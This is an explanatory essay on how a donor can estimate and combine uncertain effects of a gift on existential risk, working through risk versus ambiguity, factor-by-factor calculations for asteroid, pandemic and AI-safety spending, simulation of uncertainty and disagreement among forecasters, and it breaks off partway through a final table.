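# Estimating and aggregating one's uncertain effect on existential risk

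## What it means to change a risk by an uncertain amount

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or any other event that ruins humanity's prospects just as permanently, and existential risk is the probability that one occurs. Some donors try to lower that probability, for instance by funding research into defences against engineered pandemics. To compare such a gift with another one, or with a gift to a malaria charity, a donor needs a figure for the good it does. Nobody can count catastrophes that did not happen, so donors have to estimate how far the money shifts the probability. Reasonable estimates differ by orders of magnitude, and sometimes even over whether the money helps or harms. Deciding how to act on such different estimates is a problem in decision theory, the part of economics and philosophy that deals with choice under uncertainty.

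### Baseline risk, counterfactual effect and expected value

The baseline risk is the existential risk if the donor keeps her money. The counterfactual effect of her gift is the difference between what happens if she gives and what happens if she doesn't.

A person's counterfactual effect is easy to confuse with the good she does directly, which is a more flattering measure. *On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) describes a child drowning in a pond with room for only one rescuer. Abdullah would do the job better, but Jacinta jumps in ahead of him because she wants to be the one who does good. If she brings the child out, she can credit herself with a life saved. But Abdullah would have made a better rescuer, so by the counterfactual measure she did nothing useful and may have done harm. A donor who pays for a laboratory that a foundation was about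 to fund is in much the same position, except that the foundation still has its money, and her counterfactual effect is whatever the foundation now does with it.

Expected value is the average of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?*, a 2023 report by Laura Duffy for Rethink Priorities, a think tank that compares charitable causes, opens with a choice between two options. Option A has a 99% chance of saving 10 people, so its expected value is 9.9 lives. Option B has a 1% chance of saving 1,200 people and otherwise saves nobody, so its expected value is 12 lives. Someone who maximises expected value chooses B, but many people hesitate because B will almost certainly save no one.

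The report then adds an option C, with an estimated 3% chance of saving 1,200 people and an estimated 1% chance of causing 1,800 deaths, where the chooser is not sure of either percentage. On these estimates, C has an expected value of 36 − 18 = 18 lives, the highest of all the options. But if both chances are really 2%, its expected value is 24 − 36 = −12 lives, which is worse than doing nothing. A person who hesitates over C does not know the odds, whereas one who hesitates over B knows them and dislikes them. Most donations to reduce existential risk are more like C.

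### Three questions about one gift

Suppose a donor is considering a gift to a group that works on pandemic defences. In this invented example, existential risk this century is 10% without the gift and 9.9999% with it, a reduction of 0.0001 percentage points, or one in a million. This raises three different questions, and much confusion about the value of such gifts comes from answering one in place of another.

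The gift will almost certainly not avert a catastrophe. There is a 90% chance that no catastrophe was coming, and if one was, it will very probably happen despite the gift. The donor will never find out whether her gift made the difference, because if humanity survives the century, it would very probably have survived without her. Greaves and colleagues give an extreme version, in which a donor called Evie has $1,000 to spend and a chance of perhaps one in a trillion trillion of making the difference between extinction and survival. They point out that this is the probability that Evie makes a difference, not the baseline probability of extinction. The baseline can be large even when any one person's chance of preventing extinction is tiny.

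The gift changes the probability of catastrophe by one in a million, whether or not a catastrophe was on its way. This is a net amount. If a gift can backfire, the reduction in risk equals the probability that it averts a catastrophe minus the probability that it causes one. A gift that averts a catastrophe in three cases out of a million and causes one in two cases out of a million lowers the risk by as much as a gift that averts one in a single case out of a million and never causes any. A donor who cares only about the level of risk should be indifferent between the two, but a donor who cannot bear the thought of having caused a catastrophe will prefer the second.

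The donor may have very little evidence for that amount. The true change may be a hundred times smaller if governments would soon have done most of the work themselves. The gift may even increase the risk if the group's published results help someone build a pathogen.

Which of these questions matters depends on what the donor values. Rethink Priorities distinguishes two views of what counts as making a difference to existential risk. On the first, a gift has value only if it prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, while on the second, lowering the probability of catastrophe is valuable in itself. The report also describes an intermediate view, which it does not try to model, on which a gift counts if it was a necessary part of a series of projects that together averted a catastrophe. The distinction doesn't matter to a donor who cares only about expected value, because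 she multiplies the probability of averting a catastrophe by the value of averting it either way. It does matter to a donor who minds the chance that her money achieves nothing. If she knows precisely that her gift has a one-in-a-million chance of averting a catastrophe, it is still a large gamble on the first view, because it will almost certainly achieve nothing. On the second view it is not a gamble, because the gift is certain to lower the probability by one in a million.

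So a donor who values the lowering itself, and who knew its size, would need one multiplication. The expected difference made by an action is the change in the probability of catastrophe that the action causes, times the value that the catastrophe would destroy. A reduction in risk counts as positive. If the donor counts only the lives of the roughly eight billion people now alive, a reduction of one in a million is worth

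1/1,000,000 × 8,000,000,000 = 8,000 lives.

She might well count future generations too, which would make the second factor far larger and leave the first as it is.

The trouble is that she does not know the first factor. Each set of assumptions about the group's work gives her one estimate, that is, one value for the expected difference made:

| Assumption | Effect on the probability of catastrophe | Expected difference made (lives) |
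|---|---|---|
| The work goes as planned | lowers it by 1 in 1,000,000 | 8,000 |
| Governments would soon have done most of it | lowers it by 1 in 100,000,000 | 80 |
| The results help someone to build a pathogen | raises it by 1 in 10,000,000 | −800 |

Each row gives probabilities because nobody knows whether a catastrophe will come. A second uncertainty is which row's probabilities are right.

One reply is that the second layer isn't real, because the donor can weight each row by how likely she finds it and average the rows into a single number. That number depends on the weights. Equal weights give about 2,427 lives, while a more suspicious donor who gives the rows 5%, 15% and 80% gets −228 lives and should not donate. The second layer reduces to the first only if she has good grounds for choosing one set of weights over the other. Otherwise, she has replaced uncertainty about the rows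 with uncertainty about the weights.

### Risk and ambiguity

Decision theorists call the two layers risk and ambiguity. Risk, in their narrow sense, is uncertainty about outcomes whose probabilities are known, as with a fair die. Ambiguity is uncertainty about the probabilities themselves. The term "existential risk" uses "risk" in another established sense, to mean just a probability. Older writing often calls ambiguity "Knightian uncertainty", after the economist Frank Knight. That label is somewhat unfair to Knight, because he thought people do form a probability judgement even where they have no objective basis for one, as Machina and Siniscalchi (2013) point out in *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion*.

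Ambiguity arises even for common, well-studied risks. Gilboa and Marinacci (2011), in *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm*, imagine John, a 70-year-old smoker with high cholesterol, who wants to know his chance of developing heart disease within ten years. They entered his details into five online calculators from medical institutions and got answers from 25% to 53%. For his wife Lisa, who has the same readings, the answers ranged from 11% to 27%. Heart disease should be among the easiest risks to estimate, because there are a great many patients to learn from, each more or less independent of the others. There are very few past events to rely on for questions such as the extent of global warming, as Gilboa and Marinacci note, and there are none for human extinction.

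People treat ambiguity differently from risk. The classic demonstration is a thought experiment that the economist Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. There are two urns with 100 balls each. The known urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones. The unknown urn holds red and black balls in an undisclosed proportion, so the number of red balls could be anything from 0 to 100. The player chooses an urn, bets on the colour of one ball drawn from it, and wins $100 if the bet is right and nothing otherwise.

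Most people do not care which colour they bet on. They do care about the urn. Offered a bet on red, they would rather draw from the known urn, and offered a bet on black, they would again rather draw from the known urn. Each preference looks sensible alone. Together they rule out any single probability for the unknown urn. Let p be the player's probability that a ball from the unknown urn is red:

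- If she prefers the known urn for a bet on red, she must think red less likely in the unknown urn than in the known one, so p < ½.
- If she prefers the known urn for a bet on black, she must think black less likely there, so 1 − p < ½, which means p > ½.

The probability p cannot be both below and above ½, and if it were exactly ½, the player would have no reason to prefer either urn. An ordinary dislike of gambling cannot explain her choices, because every bet has the same two prizes. She dislikes not knowing the odds, which is called ambiguity aversion. Some people have the opposite preference and choose the unknown urn.

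The usual choice is consistent with a range of probabilities but not with any single one. Suppose the player thinks that p might be anything from 0.4 to 0.6, and she judges each bet by the least favourable value in that range (the rule called maximin). Red and black from the unknown urn then each get 0.4, which is less than the 0.5 that the known urn offers. Each value of p belongs to a different probability function, meaning a complete assignment of probabilities to the ways the world might be. She behaves as though she held several such functions at once, much as the donor holds several rows of the table. She need not be a pessimist to do this. *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) describes people who do not expect the worst, but who act as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates imply.

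The usual choice between the urns may be a mistake, because it breaks the "Savage axioms" of Ellsberg's title, a set of rules for consistent choice that the statistician Leonard Savage published in 1954. Anyone who obeys them chooses as if she had one probability function and used it to maximise expected utility, which is like expected value but allows for a dislike of risk. Each rule looks compelling on its own. But Ellsberg took the usual choice to count against the rules, at least where ambiguity is high, because many of the people he asked, including Savage, stood by their choices after thinking them over.

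In the urn example, the best argument for using a single probability is symmetry. Gilboa and Marinacci explain that the player knows exactly as much about red as about black, so she has no reason to think either colour more likely and may as well assign each a probability of one half. She can also toss a fair coin to decide which colour to back. If p is the proportion of red balls in the unknown urn, her chance of winning is then ½ × p + ½ × (1 − p) = ½, whatever the value of p. Gilboa and Marinacci warn that this symmetry makes the example misleading, and their warning applies to the donor. No symmetry connects the hypothesis that her gift lowers the risk by one in a million with the hypothesis that it raises the risk by one in ten million, and she cannot turn a harmful gift into a helpful one by tossing a coin.

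Without symmetry, the dispute is over whether an arbitrary probability is better than none. Savage's axioms give a person reason to have a probability but do not determine which one, and Gilboa and Marinacci report the argument that it may be more rational to admit ignorance than to base a weighty decision on a number picked for no good reason. That argument has force for a donor whose estimated effect is plus 2,427 lives or minus 228, depending on the weights she uses. But she must still either give or not give, and if she uses a set of estimates instead of an average, she must choose which estimates to include, which can also be arbitrary.

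### Where the term comes from

The name "expected difference made" comes from Duffy's report for Rethink Priorities, but Greaves and colleagues had already discussed donors who maximise the expected value of the difference they make. Duffy wanted to know how risk aversion changes the comparison between donating to existential risk, global health and animal welfare. In two of her models, built for donors who dislike making no difference, a gift to reduce existential risk counts only if it prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened. Those models leave out donors who value a lower probability of catastrophe for its own sake. If these donors knew how much they changed the probability, they could calculate the expected difference made with one multiplication. They don't know, so their estimates of it vary enormously. Duffy built the expected-difference-made model to combine those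 estimates into one value, giving extra weight to the worst of them.

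## Calculating the change in risk from a donation

A donor can estimate how far her gift shifts the probability of extinction by breaking the shift into smaller quantities, some of which have evidence behind them. Multiplying them gives the change in risk:

change in risk = baseline risk × share of that risk the project addresses × probability that the project has any effect × (probability of a good effect × proportional reduction − probability of a bad effect × proportional increase) × the gift's share of the project's budget

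The two probabilities inside the brackets are conditional on the project having some effect, so they add up to 1. The proportional reduction is the fraction of the addressed risk that the project removes if it goes well, and the proportional increase is the fraction it adds if it backfires.

Suppose a donor gives $1 million to a pandemic defence project with a budget of $100 million. She thinks there is a 1% risk that a pandemic ends humanity this century, and that the project addresses a tenth of that risk, say the part from laboratory accidents. She thinks the project has a 5% chance of making any difference. If it does, she thinks it has an 80% chance of cutting the risk it addresses by 1% and a 20% chance of raising it by 1%.

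| Factor | Value | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline risk from pandemics | 1% | 1 in 100 |
| Share the project addresses | 10% | 1 in 1,000 |
| Probability of any effect | 5% | 1 in 20,000 |
| Net proportional effect (0.8 × 1% − 0.2 × 1%) | 0.6% | 3 in 10 million |
| Gift's share of the budget | 1% | 3 in 1 billion |

The whole project lowers the probability of extinction by 3 in 10 million, and the gift lowers it by 3 in a billion. The result is negative only if the bracketed term is negative. If a backfire would raise the risk by 5% instead of 1%, the bracketed term becomes 0.8% − 1% = −0.2%, and the gift raises the probability of extinction by 1 in a billion, even though the project is still four times as likely to help as to harm.

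### Where the numbers come from

The baseline for natural risks can be estimated from how long humanity has survived. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, cite a calculation based on our species' survival for more than 200,000 years. It implies that humanity could expect to last at least another 87,000 years if natural causes were the only threat. This record can't be used to estimate the risks from engineered pathogens or advanced AI, because they are too new. Estimates for those risks come from expert surveys, rates of smaller accidents, or extrapolation from the sizes of past disasters.

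To find the share that a project addresses, the donor needs a breakdown of the risk by cause, and she can sometimes get part of one. For example, *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) draws on a detailed assessment of research that makes viruses more dangerous, which put the risk from deliberate misuse at about the same level as the risk from accidents. A project that prevents only accidents would then address about half of the risk from this research, and none of the risk from secret weapons programmes.

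The record of similar projects can help estimate the probability that a project has any effect. For example, in her report for Rethink Priorities, Duffy gave a campaign for road safety laws in developing countries about a 24% chance of having an effect. But people can see whether a law passes, whereas nobody could tell whether a biosecurity project that published every paper it promised had changed the risk of extinction.

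There is even less evidence about backfiring. Millett and Snyder-Beattie describe experiments, done for good scientific reasons, that made viruses spread more easily or kill more often. In one, a modified mousepox virus killed every infected animal and overcame the vaccine. Such cases show that well-meant research can produce dangerous knowledge, but they don't show how often this happens.

A donor can estimate how much a measure reduces the risk by starting with its effect on ordinary outbreaks, then adjusting for the difference between those and an outbreak that could kill everybody. This adjustment is a guess. The gift's share of the reduction equals its share of the budget if every dollar does as much good as the average dollar.

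Multiplying also requires estimating each factor conditional on the ones before it. If the project is most likely to work where governments are competent, and the risk is low there, multiplying the average risk by the average chance of success overstates the effect. The cross-cause cost-effectiveness model, a software tool that Rethink Priorities released in 2023, draws each input independently, and its developers warn that a neglected correlation could overturn the results. In their example, projects are more likely to backfire in futures in which humanity would have spread quickly through space. The expected value could then be hugely negative, because the harm would tend to occur in the futures with the most value to lose.

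### The value at stake

To get the expected difference made, the donor multiplies the change in risk by the value at stake. If she counts only the eight billion people now alive, her gift is worth

3/1,000,000,000 × 8,000,000,000 = 24 lives,

or about $42,000 per life. Greaves and MacAskill put the cost of saving a life with insecticide-treated bednets at around $4,000, so the same $1 million would save about 250 people from malaria. The pandemic gift does as well as bednets only if extinction would destroy about 83 billion lives.

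It might well destroy more than that. Alexandrie and Eden's *Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost-effective?* describes the philosopher Derek Parfit's comparison between a catastrophe that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone. If only the present generation counts, most of the loss comes from the first 99% of deaths. But Parfit argued that most of it comes from the last 1% if all generations count equally, because extinction also prevents every later generation.

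Greaves and MacAskill work with three figures for the expected number of future lives. Applied to the invented gift, they give:

| Lives at stake | Where the figure comes from | Lives saved by the $1 million gift |
|---|---|---|
| 8 × 10⁹ | People now alive | 24 |
| 10¹⁴ ("restricted") | 10 billion people a century on Earth for a million years | 300,000 |
| 10¹⁸ ("low") | A one-in-a-billion chance that humanity fills the solar system | 3 billion |
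| 10²⁴ ("main") | Larger chances of settling space or of digital minds | 3 × 10¹⁵ |

The answer in the last row is more than 100 trillion times the answer in the first because of what the donor believes about the distant future.

Expected values behave this way when the possible futures differ so much in size. Greaves and MacAskill point out that a 50% chance of there being no future people only halves the expected number. That number is much easier to raise. If we start with a future of 10 billion people a century for a million years, adding a 1% chance of a trillion people a century for 100 million years increases the expected number about a hundredfold. Greaves and MacAskill think any reasonable estimate is at least 10²⁴, but they include the smaller figures because they share the worry that the argument would otherwise depend entirely on tiny chances of speculative futures.

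By default, Rethink Priorities' software avoids the problem by counting only the next thousand years. When its developers allowed a longer future, the results depended mostly on how long humanity lasts and how fast it spreads, and hardly at all on how good each life is. With 150,000 simulated futures, the average was still positive in some runs and negative in others, and it stabilized only with billions of simulated futures. Rethink Priorities' *Causes and uncertainty*, from the same series, concludes that reducing existential risk is astronomically valuable only under a select few assumptions.

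A donor choosing between two projects that both prevent extinction can ignore the size of the future, because it multiplies the value of both by the same number. It matters when she compares either project with bednets, and she should then treat the long-run effects of both options alike. Greaves and MacAskill deliberately leave out the long-run effects of bednets, although a child who survives malaria may have descendants too. Alexandrie and Eden class both bednets and extinction prevention as measures that matter mainly because they change how many people exist.

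### Asteroids

In 1996 NASA began the Spaceguard Survey, a search for asteroids on course to hit the Earth. By 2012 it had cost $71 million and had tracked over 90% of nearby asteroids at least 1 km across. It had also tracked, over 99% of the sky, all those of 10 km or more, the size that might end humanity. Greaves and MacAskill estimate how far this lowered the risk of extinction, using inputs from Newberry (2021), in *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects?*:

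- The chance that an asteroid of 10 km or more hits the Earth in a given century is about 1 in 1.5 million.
- If one hits, the chance that it causes extinction is 1%.
- If astronomers see it coming, deflection, bunkers and food stores cut that risk by 5%.

Multiplying these three numbers gives a reduction in risk of about 1 in 3 billion. Since this reduction cost $71 million, every $100 spent reduced the risk by 5 × 10⁻¹⁶. On the restricted estimate of 10¹⁴ future people, that is equivalent to saving 0.05 lives per $100, compared with 0.025 for bednets.

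The odds of a collision come from the record of past impacts, and Newberry considers them well established. The other two inputs are assumptions. He says there is no scientific consensus that even a very large asteroid would cause extinction, and he calls the 5% a placeholder. Nobody has averted an impact before, and he avoids going into detail partly because knowing how to deflect asteroids could be dangerous.

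Even the cost is open to dispute. Newberry mentions a figure of around $70 million from 2013, but his own calculation uses $600 million, which he considers a reasonable estimate of the total to date. At $600 million, each $100 saves about 0.006 lives instead of 0.05, and the survey becomes less cost-effective than bednets on the restricted estimate.

The survey has found no large asteroid on course to hit the Earth, so the estimated chance of such an impact over the next century has dropped from 1 in 1.5 million to 1 in 150 million. The survey did not itself reduce the risk by that much, because looking at an asteroid does not change its path. Its benefit was the chance, before anyone had looked, of finding a dangerous asteroid in time to act. Newberry's placeholder estimate is that this reduced the risk by only 5%.

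A donor who gives today cannot buy a share of the original survey. She can help to find whatever large asteroids remain, which Greaves and MacAskill, again following Newberry, price at up to $1.2 billion. The calculation becomes

1/150,000,000 × 1% × 5% ÷ $1.2 billion,

or about 3 × 10⁻¹⁹ per $100. That is about 1,700 times less than the survey's average, because the remaining risk is a hundred times smaller and the bill is seventeen times larger. The average effect of a programme is its total effect divided by its total cost. The marginal effect is what the next dollar adds, and a donor needs the marginal effect.

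With 10¹⁴ future lives, Newberry's own estimate for the same work is just under $1,800 per life, while the inputs above give about $3.6 million. He treats 1 in 150 million as the chance of extinction rather than of a collision, and assumes that further work could remove nearly all of it. This removes the 1% and the 5% from the calculation, which accounts for the whole 2,000-fold difference. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021), in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, cite an older estimate by Jason Matheny that is also generous on these two points. Matheny assumes that a $20 billion deflection system would halve a one-in-a-million risk of an extinction-level impact, which comes to $400 per life.

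All these figures leave out asteroids that would kill billions without ending humanity. Newberry estimates separately that, for objects between 1 and 10 km across, the money already spent works out to about $31,600 per life. For a donor who counts only people alive around the time of the impact, this is a stronger case for the survey than the extinction risk, which gives about $27 million per present life even using the lower cost of $71 million.

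### Pandemics

Greaves and MacAskill base their pandemic estimate on Millett and Snyder-Beattie, who estimated the baseline risk in three ways because there were no past extinctions to count.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie began with an informal survey at a 2008 conference on global catastrophes, where the median participant gave a 2% chance that an engineered pandemic would cause extinction by 2100. They regard these answers as highly subjective.

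Another estimate starts from laboratory research on potential pandemic viruses. The assessment they used put the chance of an accident in the United States causing a global pandemic at 0.002% to 0.1% a year. They doubled this to allow for deliberate misuse, then multiplied it by four because they assumed that a quarter of such research is American. They also assumed that one such pandemic in 10,000 would end humanity, a figure they admit is somewhat arbitrary. This gives an extinction risk of between 1.6 and 80 in 100 million a year.

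The remaining method extrapolates from the death tolls of past attacks and wars, which follow a power law, meaning that each tenfold increase in deaths makes an event rarer by a constant factor. For terrorism with biological and chemical weapons, the factor is about three, so the share of attacks that kill more than 5 billion people would be (5 billion)^−0.5, or 14 in a million. With one attack a year, and an assumed 10% chance that an attack this deadly leads to extinction, the risk is 1.4 in a million a year. A similar calculation for biological warfare gives 0.5 in a million a year. No event in the historical data killed close to 5 billion people, so these estimates depend on the power law holding far beyond the data.

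Over a century, these methods give estimates from 1 in 600,000 to 1 in 50. Greaves and MacAskill exclude the survey and take an average of the other two estimates that keeps the larger from dominating, which gives 1 in 22,000.

Next comes the effect of money. The World Bank estimated that bringing health systems everywhere up to minimum international standards would cost $1.9 billion to $3.4 billion a year for five years and would prevent at least 20% of pandemics. Millett and Snyder-Beattie extended this to a century of protection for about $250 billion. They assumed that it would lower the risk of extinction by only 1%, because anyone trying to kill everybody would design the pathogen to get past medical defences. So

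1/22,000 × 1% ÷ $250 billion ≈ 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁶ per $100,

which is 0.02 lives per $100 on the restricted estimate, slightly worse than bednets. With the survey's 2% as the baseline, the effect would be 440 times larger.

In *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, Eli Lifland used the same $250 billion but a baseline risk of 3% this century, taken from the philosopher Toby Ord. He counted only the eight billion people now alive and got $104,167 per life. With the 1-in-22,000 baseline, the figure would be about $69 million. Lifland's own rough estimate for preventing biological catastrophes is lower, at $1,000 per life, because he thinks better projects exist than the one in the paper. Greaves and MacAskill also call the $250 billion figure very conservative, since the money would go to general health care rather than the measures most likely to prevent extinction.

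Millett and Snyder-Beattie divide the cost by N × L × R, where N is the expected number of extinction events in the century, L is the number of life-years lost in each, and R is the proportional reduction in risk. They set L at about 10¹⁶, for 10 billion people over 1.6 million years, and get results from 12 cents to $1,600 per life-year. When they discount future benefits by 1% a year, the laboratory estimate is $190,000 to $9.7 million per life-year, above the $100,000 that they describe as a typical limit for health spending in rich countries. The survey estimate is below that limit, at $770 to $30,000.

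### Artificial intelligence

For AI safety, Greaves and MacAskill say there is no hard quantitative evidence on cost-effectiveness, and their figures are judgements made in 2021. A survey of 352 AI researchers had given a median probability of 5% for an existential catastrophe from human-level AI. To be conservative, they used 0.1% for the coming century. They also judged that $1 billion of well-targeted spending would prevent the catastrophe in at least 1% of the cases where it would otherwise happen. That gives

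0.1% × 1% = 0.001%,

a reduction of 1 in 100,000 for $1 billion, or 100 lives per $100 on the restricted estimate. *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* attaches the same 0.001% to £1 billion, which gives an idea of how rough the figure is.

| Spending | Reduction in risk per $1 billion | Lives per $100 (10¹⁴ at stake) | Inputs with data behind them | Guessed inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spaceguard Survey to 2012 | 5 in a billion | 0.05 | Odds of impact, cost | Chance of extinction, benefit of warning |
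| Finding the remaining asteroids | 3 in a trillion | 0.00003 | Odds of impact | Cost, chance of extinction, benefit of warning |
| Health systems against pandemics | 2 in a billion | 0.02 | Past attacks and wars, cost of the first five years | Chance of extinction, 1% reduction |
| AI safety | 1 in 100,000 | 100 | None | Baseline risk, 1% reduction |

On the restricted estimate, only AI safety beats bednets by a wide margin, and its estimate has the least evidence behind it. That estimate could still be right, since the risk from AI may be thousands of times larger than the risk from asteroids, and 0.1% is far below what the surveyed researchers said. But nearly all of AI safety's lead comes from two numbers that nobody has measured. If the donor counts only people now alive, even AI safety comes to $12,500 per life, about three times the cost of bednets.

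The age of the estimate also matters. Greaves and MacAskill call the neglect of AI safety crucial to their argument. The only major foundation focused on it was then spending under $30 million a year, so a billion dollars was more than thirty years of its spending. Anyone using the figure now has to consider how much others have spent since and whether the baseline risk has changed.

More recent estimates are higher. Researchers often state them in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. The 2021 figure for AI is 0.1 basis points per $1 billion. Lifland's rough estimate for AI, $375 per present life, is equivalent to about 3 basis points per $1 billion. In a second 2023 report for Rethink Priorities, Duffy modelled a range of hypothetical projects, and those she did not consider implausible reduce the risk by about 0.2 to 7 basis points per $1 billion on average. These numbers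 are compatible with the 2021 figure, which Greaves and MacAskill meant as a lower bound, but they hardly confirm it. Duffy's range is not independent evidence, because she judged plausibility partly from the estimates of other researchers in the effective altruism movement.

### Choices that change the answer

The hypothetical $1 million gift received 1% of the credit because it paid for 1% of the budget. This is the average effect per million, and the marginal effect could be much smaller. If the first $50 million produces 90% of the benefit, each remaining million produces only 0.2% of it, and a $1 million gift made at that stage lowers the risk by 0.6 in a billion instead of 3 in a billion. The average can still be right for projects that achieve nothing until they reach a certain size, such as a vaccine factory that is useless half built. If the donor has no idea which of the 100 millions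 will bring the project to that size, hers has a 1% chance of producing the whole benefit, which has the same expected value as producing 1% of it for certain.

The baseline has to include everything that other people will do if the donor keeps her money. Greaves and MacAskill compare each option with wasting the resources, which suits their question about how a society should spend but overstates the effect of a donor whose project would find other support. Similarly, a researcher who puts the risk from AI at 5% in an expert survey has presumably already allowed for some safety work, so a donor who pays for work that the researcher was expecting should not subtract its effect from the 5% again.

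She can put the behaviour of other funders into the calculation directly. Suppose there is a 70% chance that a foundation would have covered her $1 million, and that the foundation will otherwise spend the money on something that lowers the risk by 1 in a billion. Her effect is then

0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.6 in a billion.

If the foundation would spend the money on something unrelated to existential risk, the result is 0.9 in a billion, plus whatever good the unrelated spending does. A gift can also attract other money, in which case the donor may have more effect than her share of the budget suggests.

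The remaining choice is how long to assume the reduction lasts. Greaves and MacAskill assume that the $250 billion for health systems lowers the risk for a century and then stops. In Rethink Priorities' software, a project changes the risk for only a few decades. If the invented project works for twenty years, and the 1% baseline is spread evenly over the century, the reduction is a fifth of the first calculation's result, or 0.6 in a billion.

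What happens after the reduction ends also affects the value at stake. Suppose the total existential risk is 10% in every century, for ever. If humanity gets through this century, the expected number of further centuries it gets through is

0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + … = 9.

At 10 billion people a century, that is 90 billion future lives, not 10¹⁴. The hypothetical donation would then save 270 lives, about as many as if it were spent on bednets. Reaching 10¹⁴ lives with the same population would require the risk to fall to about 1 in 10,000 a century. A high baseline risk makes a given proportional reduction more valuable, but if the risk stays high, it also makes the future shorter.

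A donor can consistently believe that existential risk is high now and that the future will be vast only if she expects the danger to pass. This is the "time of perils" hypothesis, which Duffy regards as very uncertain. Duffy's second report therefore counts only people living in the next 120 to 180 years. With that limit, a project has to lower the risk by about 1.5 basis points per $1 billion to be ten times as cost-effective as bednets. This is fifteen times the reduction that Greaves and MacAskill assumed for AI safety.

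## Building a set of estimates and measuring its spread

The hypothetical $1 million gift to a pandemic defence project lowers the probability of extinction by 3 in a billion, but only if each factor in the calculation has exactly the value the donor gave it. If she thinks the baseline risk from pandemics could be anywhere from 0.1% to 10%, the reduction could be from 0.3 to 30 in a billion, and she is no surer of the other factors.

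### Ranges and simulation

A donor can combine several ranges by Monte Carlo simulation. She gives each factor a range and decides how likely the values within it are. A computer picks a value for each factor at random, multiplies the values and records the result. After thousands of repetitions, she has thousands of estimates, each from its own set of assumptions.

The final estimate has a much wider range than any of the factors behind it. Suppose the calculation multiplies five factors, and the donor is 90% sure that each one lies within a factor of ten of her best guess, in either direction. If all five guesses were ten times too high, the product would be 100,000 times too high. But if the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the width of the range on a logarithmic scale grows with the square root of the number of factors. The square root of 5 is about 2.24, so she can be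 90% sure that the product is within a factor of 10 to the power 2.24, or about 170, of her best guess. The top of that range is about 30,000 times the bottom. Even if the 90% range for each factor extended only a factor of three in either direction, the top of the product's range would be nearly 140 times the bottom.

Products of many independent factors tend towards a log-normal distribution, which is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale but has a very long upper tail in ordinary units. If the five factors are log-normal, the mean of the products is about 130 times the median, and the highest 1% of products account for nearly 80% of the mean. Two runs of the same simulation can therefore give very different averages if each uses only a few hundred draws. The tail is somewhat shorter in practice because a probability can't exceed 1.

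Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2022), in *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes*, used simulation to compare AI safety with preparing foods that need little or no sunlight, such as mushrooms, for a nuclear winter or a similar collapse of agriculture. One version of their model, which took some of its inputs from a survey of researchers who study global catastrophes, gave a confidence of about 84% or more that the foods are more cost-effective. That percentage covers uncertainty about the inputs, but not the chance that the model leaves out something important.

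### Rival models and disagreeing experts

Varying one model's inputs may not reproduce another model's estimates. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's methods produced estimates of pandemic risk from 1 in 600,000 to 1 in 50 per century, and no reasonable range around the lowest estimate would include the highest. A donor who takes the methods behind both of these estimates seriously should run the calculation once with each. The invented gift then lowers the probability of extinction by either 0.0005 or 6 in a billion.

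She could also ask experts for the baseline, but they disagree too. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for 169 people. Some were specialists in subjects such as nuclear weapons and AI, and the others were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median specialist put the probability of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%.

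The gap is wider for some individual risks. The median superforecaster gave engineered pathogens a 0.01% chance of causing extinction by 2100, whereas Toby Ord's figure for existential risk from them is about 3%. The estimate for the invented gift is 0.03 in a billion with the first figure as the baseline and 9 in a billion with the second. Answers also varied widely within each group. Among superforecasters, the highest estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero estimate.

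*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion did little to narrow these differences, even though participants could win money for persuading others. Karger and colleagues suggest that people were looking for evidence to confirm what they already believed, which is easier when nobody will find out for decades who was right.

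It is unclear which group to trust. The specialists know their subjects, but they were not a random sample of specialists. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and that movement takes existential risk unusually seriously. The superforecasters had earned their reputation by forecasting no more than two years ahead.

The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had known answers by then. Both underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more. For example, AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, which the superforecasters had given a probability of 2.3% and the specialists 8.6%. But people's accuracy on the short-range questions was unrelated to their views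 of the long-range risks, so a donor can't use these results to decide whose estimate of extinction deserves more weight.

The wording of the question can also change the estimates. In a separate survey of the public, asking for odds ("1 in…") instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk by six orders of magnitude. An employee of the institute thought the tournament's participants were less susceptible to this, because most had considered the topic before or were used to probabilities. That seems likely, but even a much smaller effect would matter.

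Some disagreement comes from different views of the near future, and a donor can separate it out by making one estimate for each scenario. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), experts estimated the probability that, by 2100, AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period. The median answer was 2% if AI progresses slowly and 10% if it progresses rapidly. These figures are not probabilities of extinction, so the donor can't use them as a baseline for extinction risk.

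The estimates are sometimes correlated. Participants in the tournament who gave high figures for AI also tended to give high figures for pandemics and nuclear war. If the same people are optimistic about what a project can achieve, they will combine high baselines with large proportional reductions, and a simulation that draws the two factors independently will understate the spread.

### Five estimates for one gift

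Suppose a donor has consulted widely about the $1 million gift and is left with five sets of assumptions. In all five, the project addresses a tenth of the risk from pandemics and has a 5% chance of having any effect, and her gift pays for 1% of it. In any set that allows for backfiring, an effect has an 80% chance of being good.

| Assumptions | Baseline risk | Reduction if it works | Increase if it backfires | Estimate (billionths) |
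|---|---|---|---|---|
| A backfire would be severe | 1% | 1% | 6% | −2 |
| A foundation would have paid anyway | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0 |
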